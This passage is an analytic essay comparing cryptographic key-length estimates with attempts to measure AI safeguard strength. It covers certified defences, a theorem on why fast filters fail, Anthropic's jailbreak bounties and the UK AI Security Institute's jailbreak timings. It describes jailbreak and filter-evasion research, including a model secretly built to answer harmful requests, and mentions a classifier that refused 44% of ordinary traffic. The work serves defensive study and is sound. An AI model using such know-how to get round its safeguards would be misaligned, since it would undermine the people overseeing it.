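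One of the model's strengths is that readers who disagree with its assumptions can change them. Someone who thinks DES was adequate until 1985 can enter that date, which shortens the symmetric key length for every later year by 2.3 bits. Someone who expects computing to get cheaper more slowly can change that assumption too. The weakest part is the starting judgement about how long DES was adequate, because it depends on what commercial users could tolerate, which no experiment can settle.

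### How the estimates have fared

In the 1970s the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that the US National Security Agency (NSA) would be able to search all DES keys in about a day. The NSA said it would take more like 91 years. These estimates are about 15 bits apart, even though both sides agreed that DES had 2^56 keys. The 56-bit estimate was still correct in 1998, but 2^56 operations had become cheap. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It could search the whole key space in nine days, and it found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours.

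Better attacks have reduced the security of AES very little. In 2011, ten years after AES became a standard, Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger showed how to find an AES-128 key with about 2^126 operations, a little under four times faster than trying every key. This was the best attack on the full cipher at the time, but it reduced security by only about two bits and still required far too much computation to be practical.

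SHA-1, a hash function that turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint, did much worse. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision, and a forger could use one to replace a harmless file that someone has already signed with a harmful one. An attacker who hashes random files should find a collision after about 2^80 tries. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu reduced this to 2^69 in theory. In 2017 researchers from the Dutch institute CWI and Google produced a real collision with about 2^63 computations. SHA-1 had lost 17 bits of security, so finding a collision took roughly 120,000 times less work than SHA-1's designers had intended. But the 2005 paper gave users twelve years' warning before the first collision.

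Forecasts have mostly overestimated how fast factoring would progress. After a team factored RSA-768 in 2009, ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition* reported that it was reasonable to expect 1,024-bit keys to become similarly vulnerable within a decade. Nobody has publicly factored one yet. By the sieve formula, the work required grew by about 18 bits between the 512-bit record of 1999 and the 896-bit record of 2026, or one doubling every 18 months. Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions for RSA allowed for about 39 bits over the same period. This doesn't show that they were wrong to be cautious, because they were trying to protect keys from attackers with large budgets, some of whom work in secret, while public records usually come from academics and enthusiasts using borrowed machines.

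A team from the University of California San Diego and the French institute INRIA found a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, the attack reduces the security of 2,048-bit RSA from 112 bits to 90, and of 3,072-bit RSA from 128 to 105. The attacker must first get the owner's system to apply the private key to a vast number of chosen values without padding, the fixed formatting that signature schemes normally add. An attack on Privacy Pass, a system that lets people prove they are legitimate users without identifying themselves, requires about 2^43 requests, according to Хакер. The usual RSA signature schemes don't allow such requests, and most versions of Privacy Pass change their keys regularly.

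The team carried out the attack on a 1,024-bit key in about 1,380 core-years. This is 360 to 720 times less than the estimate for factoring such a key, a difference of about nine bits. The published levels, 80 bits for factoring and 65 for the new attack, differ by 15. Most of the gap between nine and 15 arises because the 80-bit level is several bits higher than the factoring records imply. Peer reviewers have yet to confirm the paper's findings. If they hold up, the tables were accurate enough about the work needed for factoring, but some users of RSA were relying on a different, easier problem.

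### Rainbow and SIKE

These estimates all fell gradually, and a longer key or a larger fingerprint would have offset the drop. Two candidates in NIST's competition for post-quantum standards failed much more suddenly.

Rainbow, a signature scheme published in 2005 and based on systems of quadratic equations, reached the final round of the competition. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (February 2022), Ward Beullens showed that he could recover a secret key at the lowest proposed security level in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

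SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys using mappings between elliptic curves, an approach David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. In July 2022 NIST selected it for a further round of study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single core. The designers had intended this level to be about as hard to break as AES-128. An hour on one core is about 2^43 cycles, so their estimate was too high by around 85 bits.

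Castryck and Decru relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before Jao and De Feo's proposal, but the people studying SIKE hadn't seen how to apply it. Specialists studied both schemes for more than a decade, with full access to the designs and good reasons to want to break them. This makes it hard to put much faith in an AI safeguard just because a red team failed to break it over a few weeks.

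Public review is still useful, since it exposed both flaws before NIST made either scheme a standard. Researchers have studied factoring far more and for far longer, which is a good reason to trust it more than a newer problem rated at the same number of bits.

### Quantum estimates for RSA-2048

A large enough quantum computer would also break RSA, using the factoring algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so prone to error that each reliable qubit must be built from many physical ones. Most of the debate is therefore about how many physical qubits an attacker would need and how long the computer would have to run.

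Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced this to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, lowered the estimate to below 100,000 by using more compact error-correcting codes. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, called this serious work and the claim entirely plausible, but said he had not verified the details. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) describes two estimates that the French company Alice & Bob published later that year for its own type of hardware, the smaller of which is under 23,000 qubits.

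| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 160 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | under 168 million |
| Alice & Bob, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 1.7 million |
| Alice & Bob, 2026, ten machines | 610,530 | about 75 minutes | 0.8 million |

Gidney's twentyfold reduction in qubits in 2025 came with a running time up to 21 times as long, so the total work, measured as qubits multiplied by time, may hardly have changed. A smaller machine is still easier to build, and an attacker who wants to read old messages can wait a week. Alice & Bob's estimates are lower than Gidney's in both qubits and total work, but they assume a different kind of machine, so much of the improvement depends on whether anyone can build it.

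The company's design uses "cat qubits", which suppress one of the two main kinds of error. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes a hundred years on average before an error of this kind. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* reports that the company has achieved 44 minutes. If errors came about once an hour, the attack would still be possible but would need some 45,000 qubits. No working machine of either size exists, the study has not been peer reviewed, and Chip.pl points out that Alice & Bob has an obvious commercial interest in the result.

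Longer RSA keys would add little protection against a quantum computer. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 bits multiplies the sieve's work by about 2^40, but Shor's algorithm needs only about eight times as many steps. AES is much safer because the best known quantum search at most halves its bits of security, which would still leave AES-256 with 128. The 112 bits in NIST's table therefore apply to RSA-2048 only while attackers lack a large quantum computer, and none of the estimates includes a date for when they will have one.

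### Attacks found with AI systems

AI systems have started to find cryptographic attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two that the company's researchers found in July with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which was then a candidate in a NIST selection process. The other improves on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES. Neither attack affects any system in use.

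The attack on HAWK exploits a symmetry that nobody had used before. CyberScoop reports that it halves the scheme's effective key strength, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program is expected to recover a key for HAWK-256, a smaller version, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The AES attack covers seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128. It removes a step in which the attacker had to try 256 possibilities, which reduces the work by up to eight bits, but it still needs an impractical number of chosen messages.

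The HAWK result is easier to check than the AES result. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), noted that anyone can run the HAWK program and see whether it recovers keys. Experts have to examine the argument for the AES attack because nobody can run it. A machine-checked proof can help, but only if it proves the right theorem. Green also warned that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real. If AI systems generate many claimed speed-ups, maintainers of key-length tables may spend much more of their time checking them.

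In late 2026 Anthropic published quantum algorithms for problems on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems of this kind, and most web browsers now support ML-KEM. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the new algorithms beat older ones only when a size parameter called the degree is extremely large. The standardised schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, and Anthropic states in its paper that the attacks are not practical against either standard.

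A security level applies to one key size, whereas Anthropic's result is about how the work grows as sizes increase without limit. Ryan advises people who use these schemes to do nothing for now, because a mistake while rushing to replace them would be a greater risk. He also thinks cryptographers should reassess the schemes' strengths, since somebody may improve the attack. The modulus, the size of the random errors and the rank of the lattice strongly affect whether an attack of this kind succeeds, so working out what the result means for the standards could take weeks or months.

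## Mathematical results on AI safeguards

RSA key lengths are based on the belief that factoring is hard. AI safeguards are not based on a comparable problem, but researchers have proved some results about what they can and cannot do. Some proofs guarantee that no change to an input, up to a certain size, will alter a classifier's output. Others show that, for some models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will let harmful requests through.

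### Randomised smoothing

The best-known guarantee comes from image recognition. Stronger attacks had broken most published defences against adversarial examples, so some researchers began looking for defences with proofs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly what one such method guarantees.

A smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the ordinary classifier gives the leading one on a share p of the noisy copies. No change to the image smaller than R can then alter the smoothed answer, where

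R = σ × Φ^-1(p).

Φ^-1 is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ^-1(0.99) is the point below which 99% of the distribution lies, about 2.326. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The distance between the original and changed images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with those values on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.0 allows one pixel to change from black to white, or a thousand pixels to change by 8 steps each on the usual 255-step scale.

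The proof is based on the worst possible classifier. Moving the image by a distance δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The leading answer's share falls most when the boundary between the two answers is flat and at right angles to the move. It then falls from p to Φ(Φ^-1(p) − δ/σ). In the example, a move of 1.0 lowers it from 99% to about 63%, which is still a majority. Cohen and colleagues also proved that knowing only p is not enough to guarantee a larger radius.

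The proof guarantees that no attack exists within the radius R. Like the security of the one-time pad, this guarantee holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The proof doesn't establish how hard an attack outside the radius would be, so R isn't a work factor and can't be converted into bits of security.

The radius is also hard to increase. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier was provably correct on 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3.0. Reaching 3.0 took four times as much noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. The defender could instead keep the noise fixed and prove a higher p, but that requires more copies. Even if every copy gives the same answer, 99.9% confidence in a radius of 2σ takes about 300 copies. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000, and 6σ takes seven billion.

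### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee for text. It considers an attacker who adds up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request, and an ordinary filter that labels requests harmful or safe. A procedure called erase-and-check deletes tokens in every way that could undo the addition, runs the filter on each shortened version, and blocks the request if the filter flags any of them. One of the shortened versions must be the original request, so if the filter catches the original, the procedure will block the altered request too.

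The filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests is therefore a lower bound on its detection rate after any addition of up to d tokens, so the certificate can't be better than the filter. The language model Llama 2, used as the filter, detected 92% of 520 plain harmful requests and missed the other 8% even without an attack. A smaller classifier that the researchers trained for the purpose detected all 120 of its test requests.

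The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. The last column gives the number for a prompt of n = 100 tokens and d = 20.

| Position of the added tokens | Growth in checks | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | nd | about 1,800 |
| In two blocks anywhere | (nd)^2 | up to about 3 million |
| Scattered anywhere | n^d | about 7 × 10^20 |

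The last figure is about 2^69, and the defender has to do all of this work. When Kumar and colleagues timed the small classifier against scattered additions, it took 0.3 seconds per prompt for two added tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. They also built faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts, but these have no guarantee.

### Certificates since 2025

SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, applies smoothing to chatbots. It makes N randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal version of its certificate. If each copy has a chance α of not producing a jailbreak, the defence holds whenever at least half of the copies are harmless, which happens with probability

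Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 to N (rounding N/2 up).

With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence holds 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4, it holds 37% of the time, slightly worse than using a single copy. To calculate α, the proof assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning it always fails once k or more of its characters have changed.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on two known kinds of attack. The attacks' success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed, but didn't drop to zero at any particular k, and the paper concludes that the assumption rarely holds in practice. It proposes a weaker assumption, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and uses attack data to set the bounds.

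The k-unstable assumption is probably the nearest thing to a hardness assumption in work on AI safeguards. It is precise and testable, but tests have usually shown it to be false. Its replacement is easier to believe because it summarises attacks that people have already measured, but an attacker who knows how SmoothLLM works can look for a prompt that survives more changes than the measured ones did. The assumption behind RSA, by contrast, covers every program that runs within a given time, including programs nobody has written yet.

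*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies a number of token edits instead. In outline, the classifier reads only k randomly chosen tokens out of N. If the attacker has changed r of the N tokens, the chance that the classifier reads none of the changed ones is C(N − r, k)/C(N, k). For five changed tokens in a hundred, this is 58% if the classifier reads ten tokens and 3% if it reads fifty. Raising k therefore weakens the certificate, which disappears when the classifier reads the whole prompt, but a classifier that reads only ten tokens in a hundred often can't tell what the request is about. The paper searches for the value of k that works best on test data.

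Other researchers have extended the mathematics to more defences. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) finds the worst case for a family of randomised defences by assuming that the attacker can make a fixed number of changes and makes them where they do the most damage. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) claims a guarantee for a new smoothing method and notes that many earlier jailbreak defences are supported only by test results.

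### Why distance is a poor substitute for meaning

These certificates all assume a limit on how much an attacker changes an input, measured in pixels, characters or tokens. But a person can change nearly every token in a request and still ask for the same thing, while adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A certificate for 20 added tokens therefore covers the exact requests on the test list, with or without up to 20 extra tokens, but provides no guarantee about reworded versions of them.

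Removing the limit on the attacker's changes doesn't work either. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes from an MIT class, uses the example of a stop sign. Stickers or unusual lighting can change the image far more than any certificate allows, even though drivers still see a stop sign. But an attacker who may make any change can repaint it as a yield sign, and the classifier would then be wrong to call it a stop sign. The right limit would allow every change that preserves the meaning, and nobody knows how to define this formally.

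Gluch and colleagues describe a method that Shafi Goldwasser and others proposed in 2020 to get around this problem. The attacker may submit any input, but the classifier may abstain. For each input, the classifier looks for two rules that both fit all its training examples but disagree about that input, and abstains if it finds them. With enough training examples, it rarely abstains on ordinary inputs and rarely gives a wrong answer on hostile ones. However, the proof assumes that the correct labels follow a rule from a known class of limited complexity. This may be reasonable for road signs, but for harmful help it presupposes a definition that is missing.

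### The impossibility theorem for filters

Many AI companies put a small classifier that uses little compute in front of a large model to block dangerous requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no filter of this kind can work for every model. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

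Their theorem has four main conditions:

1. The filter runs much faster than the model.
2. People can query the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings.
3. Innocent users send a wide variety of requests, and the filter must accept nearly all of them. Otherwise a filter that blocked everything would count as a success.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist.

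A time-lock puzzle is a message that takes little work to lock but a set amount of work to open. The steps must be done one after another, so extra processors don't help. In the original version, from 1996, the solver squares a number t times, keeping only the remainder after each division by n, the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, which for a 2,048-bit n can replace a billion squarings with a few thousand multiplications. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do all the squarings. A large quantum computer could find the primes and use the shortcut, but cryptographers have also proposed puzzles based on lattice problems.

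Under these conditions, there is a model and a source of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell these requests from innocent ones. Producing such a request takes about as much computation as producing an innocent one, so such a filter adds almost nothing to the attacker's work factor for that model.

The proof is a reduction, like the earlier one for encryption, but the filter takes the place of the eavesdropper. A fast filter that could recognise the harmful requests could also be used to extract information about a time-lock puzzle's contents in less time than it takes to open the puzzle. The hardness assumption rules this out, so it protects the attacker.

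Ball and colleagues also proved stronger versions for models that cooperate with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can recognise the harmful requests, even if the filter is slower than the model. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography already relies on the same assumption.

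A separate theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. It allows the filter to be slower than the model, but assumes that an answer's harm may become clear only later, after far more computation than the filter can do. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite requests. It depends on watermarks (hidden marks in generated text) that survive the rewriting.

### What the theorem leaves open

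Ball and colleagues designed the model in the theorem for the proof, and they accept that its behaviour may look contrived. As Gluch and colleagues explain, the theorem shows that every honest model has a malicious replacement that a fast filter can't make safe. It doesn't show that anyone can jailbreak a particular honestly trained model. The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result.

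Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have often turned into real ones. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. Quanta Magazine reports that an attack inspired by the theorem later got past the filters of several commercial chatbots. This is good evidence that the gap between filter and model matters in practice, but it comes from testing those chatbots, and the result could not have been predicted from the theorem alone.

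The lecture notes describe the attacker as a model and a prompt generator that collaborate, while Ball and colleagues stress that the main theorem needs no collusion. Both descriptions seem right. Any user can trigger the harmful behaviour, because the model and the user share no secret, but somebody must have built the model to behave that way.

It is also unclear how many real filters are weak enough for the theorem to apply. If the model runs for t steps in sequence, the theorem covers filters that run for fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and the model ran for a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to about a million. A filter that ran for a hundredth as long as the model would take ten billion steps, or about t^0.83, so the theorem would cover it only if ε were larger than about 0.83. Ball and colleagues observe that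 Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, is far smaller than the leading models. This shows that filters are weaker than models, but it doesn't establish that they are weak enough for the theorem to apply.

The theorem doesn't cover a filter as strong as the model. Such a filter might still fail, because somebody could fool it directly. A company could also use the filter in place of the model, but would then have to make the filter itself safe. The theorem also doesn't cover safeguards inside the model, such as refusal training or classifiers that read its internal activity. It doesn't cover checks on who is asking, because the filter receives only text.

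Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must put at least as many resources into safety as into capability, and that outside auditors should have access to a model's weights. The main theorem gives little support for giving auditors access, because the filter fails for lack of time, and knowing how the model works wouldn't help the filter open the puzzle any faster. Access would matter more in the stronger versions of the theorem, where a filter that could read the secret key inside the model could recognise the harmful requests. The main theorem also doesn't show that safety needs equal resources. It rules out filters that are much too weak, but doesn't establish how many resources would be enough.

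### The missing parts of a hardness assumption

A security level for an AI safeguard would first need a formal test for harmful help. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines a successful jailbreak with a function called Judge, which returns "true" if the model's answer fulfils the malicious intent of the request, but someone still has to supply that function. For its main example, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* replaces Judge with the probability that the model doesn't output the word "sure", which a computer can check but is only loosely related to harm. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) introduces a more careful automatic test, but the paper cautions that it can miss successful jailbreaks and shouldn't be used alone to certify a model as safe. Goldwasser, a coauthor of the impossibility theorem, told Quanta Magazine that "human values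 seem to be a moving target".

The impossibility theorem's result for request filters avoids this problem because it holds under any definition of harm. But a proof that a safeguard is secure has to specify what the attacker must not get.

The defender also has no secret that works like a key. The attacker can't predict random noise but doesn't need to guess it, because a prompt that survives most of the possible noise is enough. A classifier's weights may be secret, but the developer doesn't pick them at random from a set of known size, and anyone who uses the system can learn something about them from its answers. The stronger versions of the filter theorem do include a secret key, but the model has it, not the filter. In one version, the attacker has it too.

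Then there is the size parameter. The certificates do have settings that increase protection, but these mostly make life harder for the defender.

| Setting | What increasing it gives | What it costs the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Key length (AES) | doubles the work of a full key search with each bit | slightly more computation |
| Noise σ (smoothing) | a larger radius, if p holds up | accuracy on ordinary inputs |
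| Tokens erased, d (erase-and-check) | protection against longer additions | up to about n^d checks |
| Tokens hidden from the classifier | protection against more edits | less of the request to judge by |

None of these settings adds a known number of hours to an attack. Making a filter stricter does not either, and it also has drawbacks for ordinary users.

Finally, no reduction connects an AI safeguard to a problem that people have studied for years. A reduction starts with an attacker who wins a precisely defined game, and nobody can define that game without a test for harmful help. A developer could assume that nobody can find a universal jailbreak for its classifier in less than 1,000 hours, but this would repeat Alice's mistake, because the assumption is just the claim that the safeguard is secure.

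The lack of a reduction is probably the least serious of these problems, because AES has a security level without one. But AI safeguards also lack the other three parts, all of which AES has.

### Microsoft's formal definitions

Cryptography once had similar problems. Designers defended their ciphers with informal arguments and trusted each cipher until someone broke it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a guide by researchers at Microsoft and three universities, argues that AI security can move from informal arguments to formal definitions, as cryptography did.

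The guide treats an AI system as two procedures, one that learns a model from data and one that turns a prompt and its context into a result. A function φ marks each combination of prompt, context and result as acceptable or not. The system is p-complete if its results are acceptable with probability at least p when nobody attacks it. In the security game, the attacker has a stated list of powers, such as seeing the model or adding to its training data, and wins if the result is unacceptable. The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning minus (1 − p). If a system gives unacceptable results 2% of the time without an attack (p = 0.98) and 30% of the time under attack, the advantage is 0.28. The advantage is more informative than a bare attack success rate because it subtracts the system's ordinary mistakes and is defined for a specific list of attacker powers.

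The researchers also proved that safeguards can be combined. A "creative" model proposes a result, and a second, "boring" model accepts or rejects it. If each is secure for its own task, so is the combination. Cryptographers similarly build large systems from smaller ones.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* disputes the theorem by Ball and her co-authors about filters on answers. In that theorem, the model in effect sends secret messages to whatever measures harm, so answers to innocent requests can count as harmful. The paper points out that this contradicts the paper's own completeness requirement, which concerns how a system behaves when nobody is attacking it. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't affect the main theorem on requests. The paper also accepts that the boring model may have to be about as complex as the creative one.

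The main weakness is φ. According to the guide, nobody can write a program for it, because whether an answer is useful or harmful depends on people and circumstances. Although the game's rules are clear, an evaluator who wants to measure the advantage therefore still needs human judges or an imperfect automatic one. The theorem about combining models also assumes that each part is secure, which nobody has proved for a real language model. Of the four parts of a security proof that Koblitz and Menezes describe, the guide offers a framework for defining the attacker's goal and powers. It doesn't yet have a hardness assumption, and it assigns no security level to any system.

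Formal definitions work better for rules about what an AI agent may do with a user's files and accounts. One system the guide reviews, FIDES, labels each piece of data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and fixed rules then determine whether the agent may pass it to a particular tool. A program can check whether a confidential file is about to go to an outside address, so developers could in principle prove that an agent will never send one there, whatever prompt it receives. They can't yet do this for a rule against giving serious help with a biological weapon, because no program can reliably identify serious help.

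## Red-teaming compared with cryptanalysis

AI developers defend their safeguards much as cryptographers defend AES: they point out that many capable people have tried to break them and failed. The strength of this argument depends on how good those people were and what they had to do to succeed. It grows over time only if each test adds to the earlier ones, which happens much more with ciphers than with AI safeguards.

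### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

The best-documented trials are of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. In the original design, one classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran a bounty programme through HackerOne, a company that organises security testing, and invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red teamers and newcomers. About 183 actively participated. Participants received a description of the system and ten forbidden questions. The reward for a report was up to $15,000, depending on how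 many of the questions its jailbreak got the model to answer.

The researchers graded answers against marking schemes made from the replies of a model without safeguards to the same questions. An answer passed if it earned at least half the marks that the unguarded model earned on average. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions. Under this stricter standard, no participant passed on more than six, even with all their reports combined.

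Anthropic usually gives the red-teaming effort as more than 3,000 hours, the low end of the estimated range. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers calculated the estimate from usage logs and calibrated it with participants' own reports, which may have been too high.

Success depended heavily on the question, with only four reports getting an answer to the hardest one and more than 30 getting an answer to the easiest. Most of the high-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the marking schemes instead of defeating the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The prototype was also too strict for everyday use, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

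In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited the public to attack it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on Anthropic's website, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons, in more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got past the safeguards on all eight questions, none of them before the sixth day. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

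The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert making a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of detailed answers at all ten steps is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But the model assumes the steps are independent, and an attacker with six good answers could look for the other four elsewhere. Willison's objection is stronger for cyberattacks, where one good answer may be enough.

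### What a failed search can rule out

If a group of red teamers finds universal jailbreaks at random, one every H hours on average, the chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−T/H), which is 5% when H is a third of T. A search of 4,720 hours without success is therefore fairly good evidence that H was above about 1,570 hours for that group, or above about 1,080 hours using the lowest estimate of their effort. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, which is consistent with an average of anywhere from about 660 to more than 100,000 hours per jailbreak.

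These figures are averages over all participants, most of whom found nothing. In the public challenge, people worked for about 11 hours each and one entry in 339 succeeded, so the T/e rule gives about 3,700 hours. An attacker who recruits similar people at random should expect to need that much effort, but one who can hire the winner needs only the hours the winner worked, which may be a hundred times fewer.

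In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report how long successful red teamers took and how many queries all participants made. They count a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets passing answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
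| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | none at full detail |

The first system has the same basic design as the 2025 prototype, but Anthropic set it to refuse far fewer ordinary requests. The prototype had withstood thousands of hours of testing, while four participants or teams found universal jailbreaks for the later system in an average of 27 hours, by their own account. A failed search is evidence about one system at one setting, and some of that evidence no longer applies if the developer relaxes the setting.

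Reading requests and answers together seems to halve the rate of vulnerabilities, which would add about one bit of security. But this estimate rests on only two vulnerabilities in the combined system. If both systems had been equally strong, the combined one would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in full detail. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result therefore depended on who entered as well as how strong the safeguard was.

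Anthropic then built a version for everyday use. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's, and Cunningham and colleagues rate it the strongest of the systems they tested. The formula above suggests that those participants would need more than about 570 hours on average to find such a jailbreak. This is a weaker guarantee than the 2025 trial gave, only because the search was shorter.

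### The AI Security Institute's jailbreak times

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the first took about ten minutes to jailbreak and the second more than seven hours. By then, the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The forbidden information they extracted was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

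Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, gives two more comparisons in a talk. The table gives approximate times.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | 40 |
| One model, other harms against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

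Because the team succeeded, each time is an upper bound on the work an attack requires, as a record factorization is for RSA. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is a factor of about 40, or a little over five bits. Developers achieved this in six months, which is impressive, but Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls time a "pretty rough metric", and these two times cover different kinds of work. The team spent the ten minutes finding and applying an attack that somebody else had already published, while the seven hours included inventing a new one. If the Institute had published its new attack, the next person might also have needed only minutes, at least until the developer fixed the problem. Cryptographers avoid this confusion by counting the work of running an attack separately from the years spent discovering it.

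The time needed to break a safeguard also depends on the attackers' skill. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. If the team improves, a safeguard that takes it seven hours to break next year would be stronger than one that takes it seven hours now. The Institute expects beginners to take much longer but has not published times for them.

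More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, the Institute found that scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the improvement in robustness to deliberate investment by companies, which has gone mainly into a few areas such as biology. A single rating for a whole model would therefore be misleading. The model in the second row of the table would need one rating for biology and a much lower one for most other harms.

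### Tests in 2026

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which also ran in The New York Times, reports that Davies and his team at the AI Security Institute took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier seven-hour result was for a different harm, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had become weaker. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated method that could defeat even the best-defended systems, including classifiers that long human testing had rarely beaten.

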